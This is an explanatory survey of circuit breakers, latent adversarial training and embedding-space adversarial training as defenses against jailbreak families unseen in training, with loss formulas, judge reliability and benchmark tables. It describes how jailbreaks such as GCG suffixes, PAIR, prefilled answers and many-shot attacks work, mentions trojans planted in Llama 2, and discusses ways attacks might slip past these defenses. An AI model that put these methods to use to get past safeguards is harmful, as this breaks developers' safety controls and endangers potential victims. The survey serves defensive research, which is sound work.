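# Whether safety training on a model's internal representations holds against unseen jailbreaks

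## Jailbreaks, refusal training and what counts as an unseen attack

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as attacks on people or computer systems. That training often fails when the same request is put another way. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that refuses a direct request for help building a bomb but complies when the user asks for realistic fiction about building one. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Irpan and colleagues call the bare request the clean prompt and the version with added text the wrapped prompt. The added text can ask for a story, as in their example, or ask the model to play a character who has no rules.

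Role-play of this kind is one attack family, a group of jailbreaks built on the same principle. A family can contain thousands of prompts, and developers who train against the prompts they know will encounter others. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed training a model's internal states instead of its wording, and argued that this defense does not depend on the attack. If they are right, training on a limited set of harmful examples should protect a model against attack families absent from its training.

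Tests of that claim draw on a fairly stable group of attacks besides role-play:

- Optimized suffixes are strings of text, often gibberish, that an algorithm appends to the request and adjusts until an affirmative reply becomes likely; the standard algorithm is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).
- In PAIR (prompt automatic iterative refinement) a second language model revises the request after each reply, and TAP (tree of attacks with pruning) pursues several lines of revision at once.
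- With a prefilled answer, the attacker writes the first words of the model's own reply and the model carries on from there.
- Many-shot attacks place a long series of sample exchanges, in which an assistant complies, ahead of the real request.
- Rewording and translation keep the request but change its phrasing, its tense or its language.
- Multi-turn attacks begin with harmless messages and approach the harmful request gradually.

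These attacks require different kinds of access. GCG uses the model's gradients, so the attacker needs a copy of the model, although a suffix found on one model sometimes works on another. Rewording and multi-turn attacks need only a chat window. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its answers, and Zou and colleagues note that some proprietary services allow it too. Zou and colleagues also test attacks that alter the vectors inside the model. Few real attackers could do this, and the tests are meant to approximate the worst case.

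### Refusal training and adversarial training

Refusal training is the usual defense. Developers fine-tune a model that already follows instructions (train it a little further) on harmful requests paired with refusals. Each training step makes the refusal a more likely reply to the request. Some versions also include a harmful reply to the same request and make it less likely. In both versions, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) depends only on the text the model produces, so this is output-level training.

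The training pairs cover requests that resemble those in the data, but a wrapped prompt may resemble none of them. Irpan and colleagues also cite the hypothesis of Qi and colleagues (2024) that current safety training is shallow, so once a user gets past refusal in the first few steps of a reply, the rest of the jailbreak becomes much easier. A prefilled answer skips those steps.

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built a version called R2D2, which kept a pool of 180 attack prompts, used GCG to update some of them against the current model at every training step, and trained the model to refuse them. GCG then succeeded in 5.9% of attempts, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, which had conventional safety training. R2D2 started from a different base model, so the training method does not account for the whole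 gap. The improvement was smaller against PAIR, TAP and other attacks that do not resemble GCG. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that adversarial training may need several diverse attacks before its protection generalizes. Generating them is slow when a single GCG prompt can take 20 minutes to compute, and the training still cannot include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

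Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training (LAT) work at a different point in the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B. At each position, a layer computes an update from the vector there and those at earlier positions, then adds the update to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

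A model's activations are the vectors it computes as it processes text. They carry information about the text that may not appear in the model's output. For instance, Zou and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless replies using activations alone. Representation-level training either computes its loss on these vectors or perturbs them while the model learns.

### New attack, new harm or new conversation

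An attack is unseen if the defense's training data contains no examples from its family. By this standard, every family in the main evaluation of circuit-breaker models by Zou and colleagues was unseen, because the training set held harmful text but no jailbreak prompts. However, they used ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set to help choose the method's settings, so the developers had seen some attacks even though the model had not trained on them.

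The kind of harm requested can also be new. If a defense recognizes harmful content by its subject and was trained on weapons, it could fail on a role-play about fraud even if its training included many role-plays. The circuit-breaker training set covers a wide range of harm categories. Zou and colleagues removed samples whose wording overlapped heavily with HarmBench's standard test requests, which prevents the model from memorizing the test but leaves the categories in the training set. Their main results therefore cover new attacks that request broadly familiar kinds of harm. They also ran a separate experiment with category-specific training sets.

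Finally, the form of the conversation may differ from anything in training. A defense trained on one request and one reply may behave differently after ten messages, or when the model can call software tools or look at images. Zou and colleagues limit their robustness claim to single-turn conversations. They also tested circuit breakers on image inputs and tool calls, but first added harmful examples in each of those formats to the training data. Those tests show that the method can work in other settings, but not that text training carries over to them.

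### What "few labels" refers to

The amount of supervision is equally hard to compare, because the methods do not label the same thing.

| Training method | What the developer supplies | Attack prompts in training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Harmful requests with refusals | Not required |
| Adversarial training (R2D2) | Harmful requests, target replies and a refusal | Yes, renewed during training |
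| Circuit breakers | Harmful texts and harmless texts | None |
| LAT | Harmful requests, each with a harmful and a harmless reply | None; an adversary perturbs activations |
| Consistency training | Pairs of clean and wrapped prompts | Yes |

For circuit breakers, the labels only determine which texts the training should disrupt and which it should preserve. Irpan and colleagues describe the method as needing labeled data for a harm classifier, which is slightly misleading because the main circuit-breaker method has no separate classifier. Zou and colleagues prompted a language model without safety training to write the harmful requests and answers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used three language models to produce their data, one each for requests, harmful replies and refusals.

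In consistency training, the developer records how the model handles a clean prompt and trains it to treat a version wrapped in a jailbreak the same way, matching either the words of the reply or the activations. Irpan and colleagues call this largely self-supervised because nobody has to label text as harmful. But someone still has to supply the wrappers, and each one is an example of an attack. Supervised steering also relies on example attacks, which are among the labeled examples developers use to learn an adjustment to the activations. Few harm labels can therefore accompany training examples from many attack families. If a consistency-trained model resists a role-play attack after training on role-plays, that result counts as a test on a seen attack family, not an unseen one.

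### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure of a defense is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge counts as producing harmful compliance. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, for a harmful behavior y and N attack prompts x₁ to x_N,

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's reply and the judge c returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. Lower is safer.

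Many papers use a more generous version, in which a request counts as broken if any one of several attempts succeeds, so the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes roughly 60% after 90 attempts. They also sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each with no jailbreak. A single round had produced no successes. After 100 rounds, a language-model judge that rated how specific and convincing the replies were counted half of the requests as successes, though some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated.

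A model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0% but is useless, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. Zou and colleagues measured this on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama 3 8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% for a Mistral model. The R2D2 model refused 10.6% of the requests.

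The difficulty of a test for over-refusal depends on its requests. WildChat is a collection of requests from real users, and many of them are far from the boundary between harmless and harmful. Sheshadri and colleagues instead had GPT-4 write harmless requests in the style of their harmful ones, and found that compliance fell from 97.6% to 96.2% when they applied their full method to Llama 2. Because the requests differ, the results of these two tests cannot be used to rank the methods. Some public tests are also unsuitable for particular models. Zou and colleagues included XSTest, a standard over-refusal dataset, among the harmless examples in their training data, so a good XSTest score would be weak evidence that their models avoid over-refusal.

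### HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the choice of judge

HarmBench is one of two benchmarks that supply many of the requests and judges in this field. It contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that involve images, across seven categories, from cybercrime to copyright violation. Its text judge is a classifier that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned from Llama 2 13B. They count an attack as successful if the model exhibits the behavior or clearly tries to, so malicious code counts even if it would not run. They chose this standard to separate a model's safety from its competence.

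Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, wanted to know how much an attacker gains. Their benchmark has 313 forbidden prompts, and its judge scores a reply by

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where refused is 1 or 0 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that is willing but vacuous scores close to zero. Such replies are common, because jailbreaks that overcome refusal also tend to make the model less capable. The same set of replies can therefore yield a higher ASR on HarmBench's definition than on StrongREJECT's, with neither judge in error.

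Other disagreements are scoring errors. Early studies counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. When Souly and colleagues compared judges with human raters on a scale from 0 to 1, this method overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while HarmBench and StrongREJECT were each off by about 0.01. Nguyen and colleagues found a more extreme case, in which translation into low-resource languages had an attack success rate of 96.0% under phrase matching but 2.7% when judged by a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. They read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that in 31 of them it had only translated the request back into English.

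Judges that don't rely on phrase matching can still be unreliable, and results differ widely between studies. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six judges on 400 human-labeled replies, including refusals, and found that StrongREJECT agreed with the human label in 89.5% of cases and HarmBench in 88.3%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642 replies in its dataset as harmful, but human raters judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four other judges performed close to chance. For example, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of one model's replies to plain requests and 58% of another's.

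The difference lies mainly in the samples. Mu's contains plenty of clear refusals and clear successes. The other sample contains only replies that had already triggered one judge, and part of it comes from an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. With so many attempts, even a judge that rarely errs will produce many false alarms. The near-chance figure describes judge accuracy on the kind of reply that decides an attack success rate when a defense is strong and real successes are few, not judge accuracy in general. After reading samples from their own results by hand, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the attacks StrongREJECT had classified as successful were false positives.

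Automated judges can also mark harmless answers as unsafe. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared two of them with human labels on multi-turn attacks and found that Llama Guard often made this error. GPT-4.1-mini made it less often but agreed poorly with the human raters on some models.

Circuit breakers often turn a harmful reply into incoherent text, which is hard to score. Phrase matching would count that text as a successful attack because it contains no refusal. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that language-model judges may also misclassify such text, but its tests did not include circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues used the HarmBench classifier and checked its labels by hand.

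## How circuit breakers and latent adversarial training work

Models trained with circuit breakers often produce incoherent text because the training doesn't specify what should replace a harmful answer. Refusal training teaches the model to give a refusal instead. Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses the same loss as refusal training but perturbs the model's activations during training.

### Refusal training with toward and away terms

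Each training example has a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful reply r to the same request. Sheshadri and colleagues use a loss with two terms, based on the one that Mazeika and colleagues designed for R2D2:

L = −log P(c | x) − log(1 − P(r | x))

Given the request x, the model assigns probability P(c | x) to the refusal c and P(r | x) to the harmful reply r. The "toward" term, −log P(c | x), falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the "away" term, −log(1 − P(r | x)), falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely.

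Suppose each reply is a single token and the model gives the refusal and the harmful reply a probability of 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, each term is 0.69 and the loss is 1.39. If training raises the probability of the refusal to 0.9 and lowers that of the harmful reply to 0.05, the loss falls to 0.16. Developers usually add a third term that rewards ordinary answers to harmless requests, because otherwise a model could reduce the loss by refusing everything.

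R2D2 applies the same two terms to its pool of GCG prompts, using one fixed sentence as the refusal. The away term directly opposes GCG's search.

Because this loss depends only on the text, a model can lower it by refusing requests like those in the training data while keeping everything it needs to write the harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research suggesting that fine-tuning mostly suppresses capabilities instead of removing them. As further evidence, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that researchers have recovered undesirable abilities by deleting some of a model's weights or training it on a few examples. Circuit breakers and LAT are both attempts to make a deeper change.

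### Representation rerouting step by step

Representation rerouting (RR), the main circuit-breaker method, compares the original model, which stays frozen, with a copy that has LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. These are small trainable matrices attached to the copy's existing weights, and training changes only them. Zou and colleagues chose adapters over changing the weights directly because training was more stable and the copy kept more of its ordinary behavior.

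Each training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful text from the circuit breaker set, and a batch from the retain set, which holds text that the model should go on treating as before.
2. Run both models on both batches and record their activations.
3. On the harmful text, compute the rerouting loss, which is high when the copy's activations point in the same direction as the original's.
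4. On the retain set, compute the retain loss, which is high when the copy's activations differ from the original's.
5. Add the two losses, using weights that change over the course of training, and adjust the adapters to reduce the total.

Zou and colleagues computed the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20 and attached adapters to every linear layer from 0 through 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on a single A100 graphics processor. The developer then deploys only the trained copy, which costs no more to run than the original.

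### The rerouting loss

For a given token and layer, let a be the activation in the original model and b the activation in the copy. The loss is

L_s = ReLU(cos(a, b)), where cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine measures the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they point in opposite directions. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

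Real activations in these models contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Let the original activation be (3, 4), which has length 5. If the copy's activation is (4, 3), also of length 5, then

cos = (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96

The vectors are nearly parallel and the loss is high. If training moves the copy's activation to (4, −3), then

cos = (3 × 4 − 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0

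and the loss is zero. It would also be zero at (−3, −4), where the cosine is −1, because of the ReLU. Zou and colleagues wanted training to stop at a right angle and not continue toward the opposite direction.

The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. If the copy added ten times (4, −3) to the original vector, the result would be (43, −26) and the loss only about 0.10, even though (3, 4) is still part of the sum. Something like this may happen in practice, since Zou and colleagues observed that activations often became much longer once circuit breaking set in, although the loss does not require longer activations. Llama and Mistral models rescale a vector before each layer uses it, so a large added component leaves little of the original one.

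The adapters stop at layer 20, and the later layers keep their original weights. These later layers now receive vectors unlike the ones they previously turned into harmful text. Zou and colleagues report that a circuit-breaker model under attack commonly starts a harmful answer, then switches to meaningless output before it produces anything dangerous.

Zou and colleagues also tried other targets for the harmful activations. An earlier method for removing knowledge from models, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes these activations toward a fixed random vector. With Llama 3, training on the RMU loss failed to converge. A version that drew a new random vector with positive entries at each step did converge, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. With Mistral, attacks succeeded 2.8% of the time under RMU and 7.0% under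 the cosine loss, but the RMU model scored 7.1 instead of 7.5 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Zou and colleagues preferred the cosine loss for its stability and its balance between robustness and capability.

### The retain loss and the changing weights

The retain loss is the ordinary distance between the two activations:

L_r = ‖a − b‖₂

The distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is √2, or about 1.41, and it is zero only if the vectors are identical. The retain loss also penalizes changes in length. If the copy's activation is (6, 8), it has the same direction as the original's (3, 4), so their cosine is still 1, but the distance between them is 5.

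At step t of T, the total loss is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r

where α is a constant that Zou and colleagues set to 10 for Llama 3 and 5 for Mistral. The weights at the beginning, middle and end of training are:

| | t = 0 | t = T/2 | t = T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on rerouting | α | 0.75α | 0.5α |
| Weight on retention | 0 | 0.25α | 0.5α |
| For Llama 3 (α = 10) | 10 and 0 | 7.5 and 2.5 | 5 and 5 |

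Training begins by disrupting the harmful activations and gives increasing weight to preserving the others, until the two goals are weighted equally at the end. The retain loss starts at zero because the copy is initially identical to the original, so there is little to preserve at first. Even with equal weights, the two losses can still differ in influence, because the rerouting loss cannot exceed 1 while the distance in the retain loss has no upper limit.

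### Answers without requests, and refusals to keep

The rerouting loss pushes the copy's activations away from the original model's activations on harmful text, whatever those activations represent. If the original has strong safety training, a harmful request may put it into a state that leads to refusal, even when the training example continues with a harmful answer. Training on that example could then disrupt the refusal and leave the process that produces harmful answers unchanged.

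To avoid this, Zou and colleagues deleted the request from harmful examples and kept the answer. The model then processes the answer as if it were already partway through writing it, which is roughly its situation once a jailbreak has got past refusal. Adding refusal-bypassing examples to Llama 3's circuit breaker set reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

The retain set contains ordinary conversations from UltraChat and the over-refusal dataset XSTest. For Llama 3, Zou and colleagues also added examples of the model refusing harmful requests. The rerouting loss applies to user text as well as the model's replies wherever the circuit breaker set contains both. Without the refusal examples, training could therefore also reroute the activations that lead to a proper refusal, and a plain harmful request might produce gibberish.

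When Zou and colleagues left out the refusals, average attack success was even lower, at 0.6%, but the model did worse on MT-Bench. They accepted somewhat less robustness to keep the model more useful. They made neither adjustment for Mistral, which had no refusal training to preserve.

### Latent adversarial training

RR changes the model's activations directly without specifying what it should output. LAT trains the model to produce an output the developer has chosen, even under adversarial perturbations to its activations.

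Casper and colleagues describe the method by dividing the model in two at a chosen layer. The function f turns the text x into activations at that layer, and g turns those activations into an output. If y is the desired output, L is the loss and δ is a disturbance added to the activations, the objective is

min over θ of Σ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the model's weights and ε is the largest disturbance allowed. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step, the maximum, holds the weights fixed and searches for the disturbance that does most to prevent the desired output. The outer step, the minimum, holds that disturbance fixed and changes the weights so that the model produces the desired output anyway.

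The search uses projected gradient descent, which changes δ a little at a time in the direction that most helps the attack and shortens δ whenever its length exceeds the limit. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), the limit is 1 and the search arrives at δ = (1.2, −0.9), which has length 1.5. The algorithm shortens δ to (0.8, −0.6), and the later layers receive (3.8, 3.4). After training, the model runs without these disturbances.

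This is untargeted LAT, because the search only tries to move the model away from good behavior. If the desired output is a refusal, a disturbance succeeds whenever it prevents the refusal, even if the model then writes nonsense. Sheshadri and colleagues instead used targeted LAT, in which the search tries to produce a particular harmful answer ỹ:

min over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), ỹᵢ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

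For jailbreaks they built both steps from the refusal-training loss. Writing P(· | x, δ) for the model's probabilities under the disturbance, the two losses are

attack loss = −log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ))

defense loss = −log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ))

The attack loss is the defense loss with the refusal and the harmful reply swapped. The inner step optimizes a perturbation to make the harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted LAT protected about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks, but much less well against prefilled answers and GCG.

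They disturbed the residual stream at four layers (8, 16, 24 and 30), with a separate limit on the disturbance at each layer, and only at the prompt's token positions. They did not disturb harmless conversations. To preserve ordinary behavior, they trained Llama 2 on good answers to harmless requests, and penalized Llama 3 for giving possible answers different probabilities than a frozen copy of the original model did. That penalty serves the same purpose as RR's retain loss but compares outputs instead of activations.

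### Embedding-space adversarial training

The disturbance can also be added before the first layer, to the token embeddings. An embedding is the first vector that represents a token, and the model looks it up in a table. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, train against small changes to these vectors. Their method resembles targeted LAT, except that f is only the lookup table.

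For a prompt with tokens v₁ to vₙ and embeddings E(v₁) to E(vₙ), the disturbed input is

E(v₁) + δ₁, ..., E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every token

The disturbed vectors need not correspond to any token, so they can represent inputs that no user could type. Searching for them takes much less computation than GCG, because a vector can change gradually in whichever direction helps the attack, while GCG has to choose among a vast number of token combinations. Xhonneux and colleagues calculated that R2D2 needed about 128 times as much computation as their method for one attack example, and 299 times as much for the whole training run.

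Xhonneux and colleagues' main algorithm, CAT, combines toward, away and utility terms. For the away term, CAT minimizes log P(r | x, δ), while R2D2 minimizes −log(1 − P(r | x, δ)). The difference is greatest when the harmful reply is already unlikely. If its probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, R2D2's term falls by about 0.01 and CAT's by 4.6. CAT's term can fall without limit, so they added a cutoff beyond which further reductions count for very little. They also tried R2D2's version and could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used that version successfully in LAT, so the problem may depend on the rest of the setup.

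Xhonneux and colleagues also developed a variant called CAPO, which compares the model's preference for the safe reply with the original model's. This comparison discourages large departures from the original, so CAPO needs no separate set of harmless conversations.

Xhonneux and colleagues found that training against vectors that nobody could type also protected models against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm. This was not an obvious result, as they set ε between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. Replacing a word can cause a far larger change, since two vectors of average length at right angles are about 1.4 lengths apart. The researchers tested on 40 requests, so each success or failure changed the measured rate by 2.5 percentage points.

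Fu and Wang (2026) say that the reason embedding-space training resists jailbreaks was unknown, and offer a mathematical explanation in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. They study simplified transformers that receive several worked examples of a linear relationship and must predict the answer to a new one. An attacker alters some of the examples. Fu and Wang prove an upper bound on the model's error under this attack and show that the bound falls as the disturbances used in training get larger. They say this clearly explains the resistance to jailbreaks, but the proof concerns linear regression, a task that doesn't involve refusing requests.

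The bound in their theory depends on the singular values of the embedding table, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. The bound is lowest when these values are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang applied this to real models by adding a penalty for uneven singular values to CAT. In tests on six language models against six attacks, they report a better balance between robustness and usefulness, which gives the theory some support outside its simplified setting.

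Other researchers have put real attacks back into the training, so those attack families no longer count as unseen. *MixAT* (2025) combines perturbed embeddings with jailbreak prompts, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes its method's running time as comparable to CAT's.

The methods differ in what they disturb and in what their loss measures:

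| Method | Disturbance during training | Quantities in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | None | Probabilities of replies |
| R2D2 | Optimized suffix in the prompt | Probabilities of replies |
| Embedding-space adversarial training | Bounded changes to token embeddings | Probabilities of replies |
| LAT | Bounded changes to activations in hidden layers | Probabilities of replies |
| RR | None | Angles and distances between two models' activations |

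Only RR computes its loss on activations. Sheshadri and colleagues' full version adds both embedding-space training and LAT to refusal training, so its results cannot be credited to disturbances in the hidden layers alone.

### Why the protection might extend to unseen attacks

Zou and colleagues argue that a language model produces a harmful answer over many steps, and that an attacker has to influence the model at each one. Optimized suffixes and role-plays are very different prompts, but both succeed only if the model produces harmful content. Zou and colleagues hold that the internal representation behind this content is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If many attacks lead to the same harmful representation, a defense that blocks it will block all of them without having to recognize any.

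Zou and colleagues consider harmful outputs well defined enough to cover with examples, unlike the prompts that might produce them. On this view, developers need examples of bomb instructions but no longer need to anticipate every prompt that might elicit them. Deleting the requests from the training examples follows the same reasoning, since it leaves only the harmful answers.

The case for LAT starts from the same contrast between many prompts and fewer internal states. Casper and colleagues argue that a model gradually compresses its input into more abstract features, so a failure that is hard to trigger with a prompt may be easier to trigger by changing the features directly. Training against such changes could repair weaknesses that no one has found a prompt for. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) also gives this as the method's purpose, with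 the changes standing in for attacks that nobody has written. Casper and colleagues do not expect real attackers to have access to the model's activations.

Let f(x) be the model's activations on a request x, and let x′ be a jailbreak version of x. Suppose that f(x′) = f(x) + δ, where the length of δ is at most ε. If the model refuses x under every disturbance to its activations of length up to ε, it must also refuse x′, whichever attack family x′ belongs to.

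Casper and colleagues tested untargeted LAT on several kinds of failure that were absent from training, though not on jailbreaks. Their clearest results came from an image classifier tested against 18 kinds of attack it had not trained on. LAT gave better combinations of ordinary accuracy and robustness than adversarial training on the images themselves, which often made the classifier more vulnerable to these attacks.

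The results with language models were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted trojans in Llama 2 that made it write nonsense in response to certain trigger words, then trained it further on text without the triggers. LAT removed the trojans more effectively than embedding-space training on one dataset and less effectively on another. In some configurations, both methods made the trojans harder to remove. The idea that disturbances can stand in for unknown failures therefore had some experimental support before anyone applied it to jailbreaks, mostly from experiments on images.

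### What the argument for circuit breakers assumes

The argument that this training holds against unseen jailbreaks assumes that different attacks lead to activations similar enough for adapters trained on harmful answers to change all of them. The activations cannot be identical, because an activation in a transformer depends on all the text before it. For example, the same harmful sentence has different activations after a role-play than after a plain question.

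An activation classifier that Zou and colleagues trained on the same data as the circuit breakers provides some evidence for this. When they used it to stop replies midway, it reduced the success of several attacks that were not in its training data. However, none of those attacks was designed to evade the classifier.

The circuit breaker set must also cover the harmful outputs that matter. Zou and colleagues say that even a limited number of examples has effects beyond the training data, but that results are generally better when the data matches the kinds of harm the developer wants to prevent. Coverage includes form as well as subject, because a harmful answer written as code, as a story or in another language may produce different activations from the plain English answers in the training set. An attacker might also split a harmful task into questions whose answers are each harmless,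 so there may be no harmful state to detect in any single reply.

Circuit breakers work well only if the model's harmful states are distinct from its harmless ones. A chemistry lesson and instructions for making a poison share much of their vocabulary and some of their content. If they also produce similar activations, the rerouting loss and the retain loss will conflict, and the model will either remain vulnerable or lose some of its ability to answer legitimate questions.

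Finally, the method works only if the model cannot use activations that have been moved to a right angle, and the loss does not ensure this. If the copy rotated every harmful activation by 90 degrees, as from (3, 4) to (4, −3), the loss would be zero, but all the differences between harmful activations would remain. The layers after layer 20 probably could not use the rotated vectors, because the weights in those layers have not changed. But harmful information can remain even when the rerouting loss is low, and an attack might find inputs that restore something close to the original activations.

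### What the argument for LAT assumes

The disturbances in training have to resemble the changes that real prompts cause. Casper and colleagues note that many internal states are out of reach of any prompt, and they regard this as an advantage because a search over internal states can find weaknesses that a search over prompts would miss. But training against these unreachable states may also make the model less useful without making it safer. To limit this risk, they kept the disturbed activations within the range of values in the current batch of data.

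The opposite mismatch is more serious. A long jailbreak might change the activations by more than ε, and the formal argument then no longer applies. Casper and colleagues write that the size of a disturbance is difficult to interpret and that there is no principled way to choose it. They also found that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer. Sheshadri and colleagues chose both the limit and the layers by experiment, trying several values for the limit and settling on four evenly spaced layers.

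The formal version also requires f(x′) and f(x) to have the same number of vectors, but most jailbreaks add tokens to the request, and a many-shot attack may add thousands. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the positions of the original prompt, whereas a prefilled answer adds tokens to the reply. Changes at the prompt do affect later positions, so training may still help against such attacks, but the formal argument does not show that it must. For ordinary adversarial training, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* cites evidence that training on suffixes of one length protects against much longer ones. This is generalization within an attack family, and a role-play or a prefilled answer differs from a suffix in more than length.

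The argument also depends on the model withstanding every disturbance within the limit, but training includes only those the search finds. Projected gradient descent follows the slope of the loss and can miss a more damaging disturbance elsewhere. Targeted LAT narrows the search further, because it looks only for disturbances that elicit the harmful replies in the training data. A weakness that leads to another kind of harmful reply may never come up in training.

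## Benchmark results on attacks left out of training

A direct way to test the claim is to train a model on harmful text alone, then attack it with jailbreaks left out of training. Zou and colleagues did this in 2024 with RR on two open-weight models, Mistral 7B Instruct v2 and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They released the trained models, and later researchers have reused both the models and the test design.

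### Representation rerouting under ten conditions

Zou and colleagues sent each model harmful requests from HarmBench, first with no attack and then with nine kinds of attack. The figures are attack success rates in percent:

| Condition | Mistral, original | R2D2 | Mistral with RR | Llama 3, original | Llama 3 with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Manual jailbreaks | 77.4 | 14.2 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
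| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 21.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8 | 68.7 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translation | 34.1 | 4.7 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilled answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Input embeddings | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Internal activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

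TAP-Transfer reuses prompts that TAP generated for another model. The embedding attack optimizes the input vectors directly. The last attack adds a vector to the model's activations to make the model less likely to refuse.

Representation rerouting (RR) reduced the average attack success rate by 87% for Mistral and 90% for Llama 3. MT-Bench scores hardly changed, going from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama 3.

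Three attacks that ordinary chat users cannot carry out (prefilled answers, input embeddings and internal activations) account for two thirds of the original Llama 3's average attack success rate. But the result does not depend on these attacks. Over the six that work through the prompt alone, RR lowered the average by about 85% for both models, from 18.7% to 2.6% for Llama 3 and from 74.8% to 11.0% for Mistral. Llama 3's two zeros, on manual jailbreaks and AutoDAN, add little to this result because both attacks worked less often on the original model than plain requests did.

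PAIR was the most successful of the prompt attacks against both RR models. RR reduced PAIR's success rate by 66% for Mistral and 60% for Llama 3, whereas it reduced the success rate of prefilled answers by about 95%. One possible explanation is that PAIR, unlike TAP-Transfer, can adapt to the defended model's replies. PAIR's rewording may also soften a request until the answer no longer resembles the harmful text in the training set. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

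Translated requests test whether training on English text also protects a model in other languages. Zou and colleagues translated the requests into six languages and the replies back into English. With RR, Llama 3's attack success rate was at most 5.0% in every language. RR protected Mistral less evenly, cutting its rate from 50.7% to 6.6% in Italian but only from 31.2% to 12.8% in Thai.

Zou and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 0.8% for Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling activations. Only the embedding attack succeeded, in 7.9% of attempts. Because Cygnet combines several methods, it is hard to tell from this result how much RR contributes.

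*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reproduces part of the main result with its own attacks on the released RR models. On Llama 3, prefilled answers succeeded 3.3% of the time and GCG 3.4%, close to the original 3.3% and 2.5%. For plain harmful requests, the paper reports a success rate of 13.44% on both Mistral and Llama 3, much higher than the original 4.9% and 1.2%. The identical figures for two different models may indicate a copying error.

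### The cost in refused harmless requests

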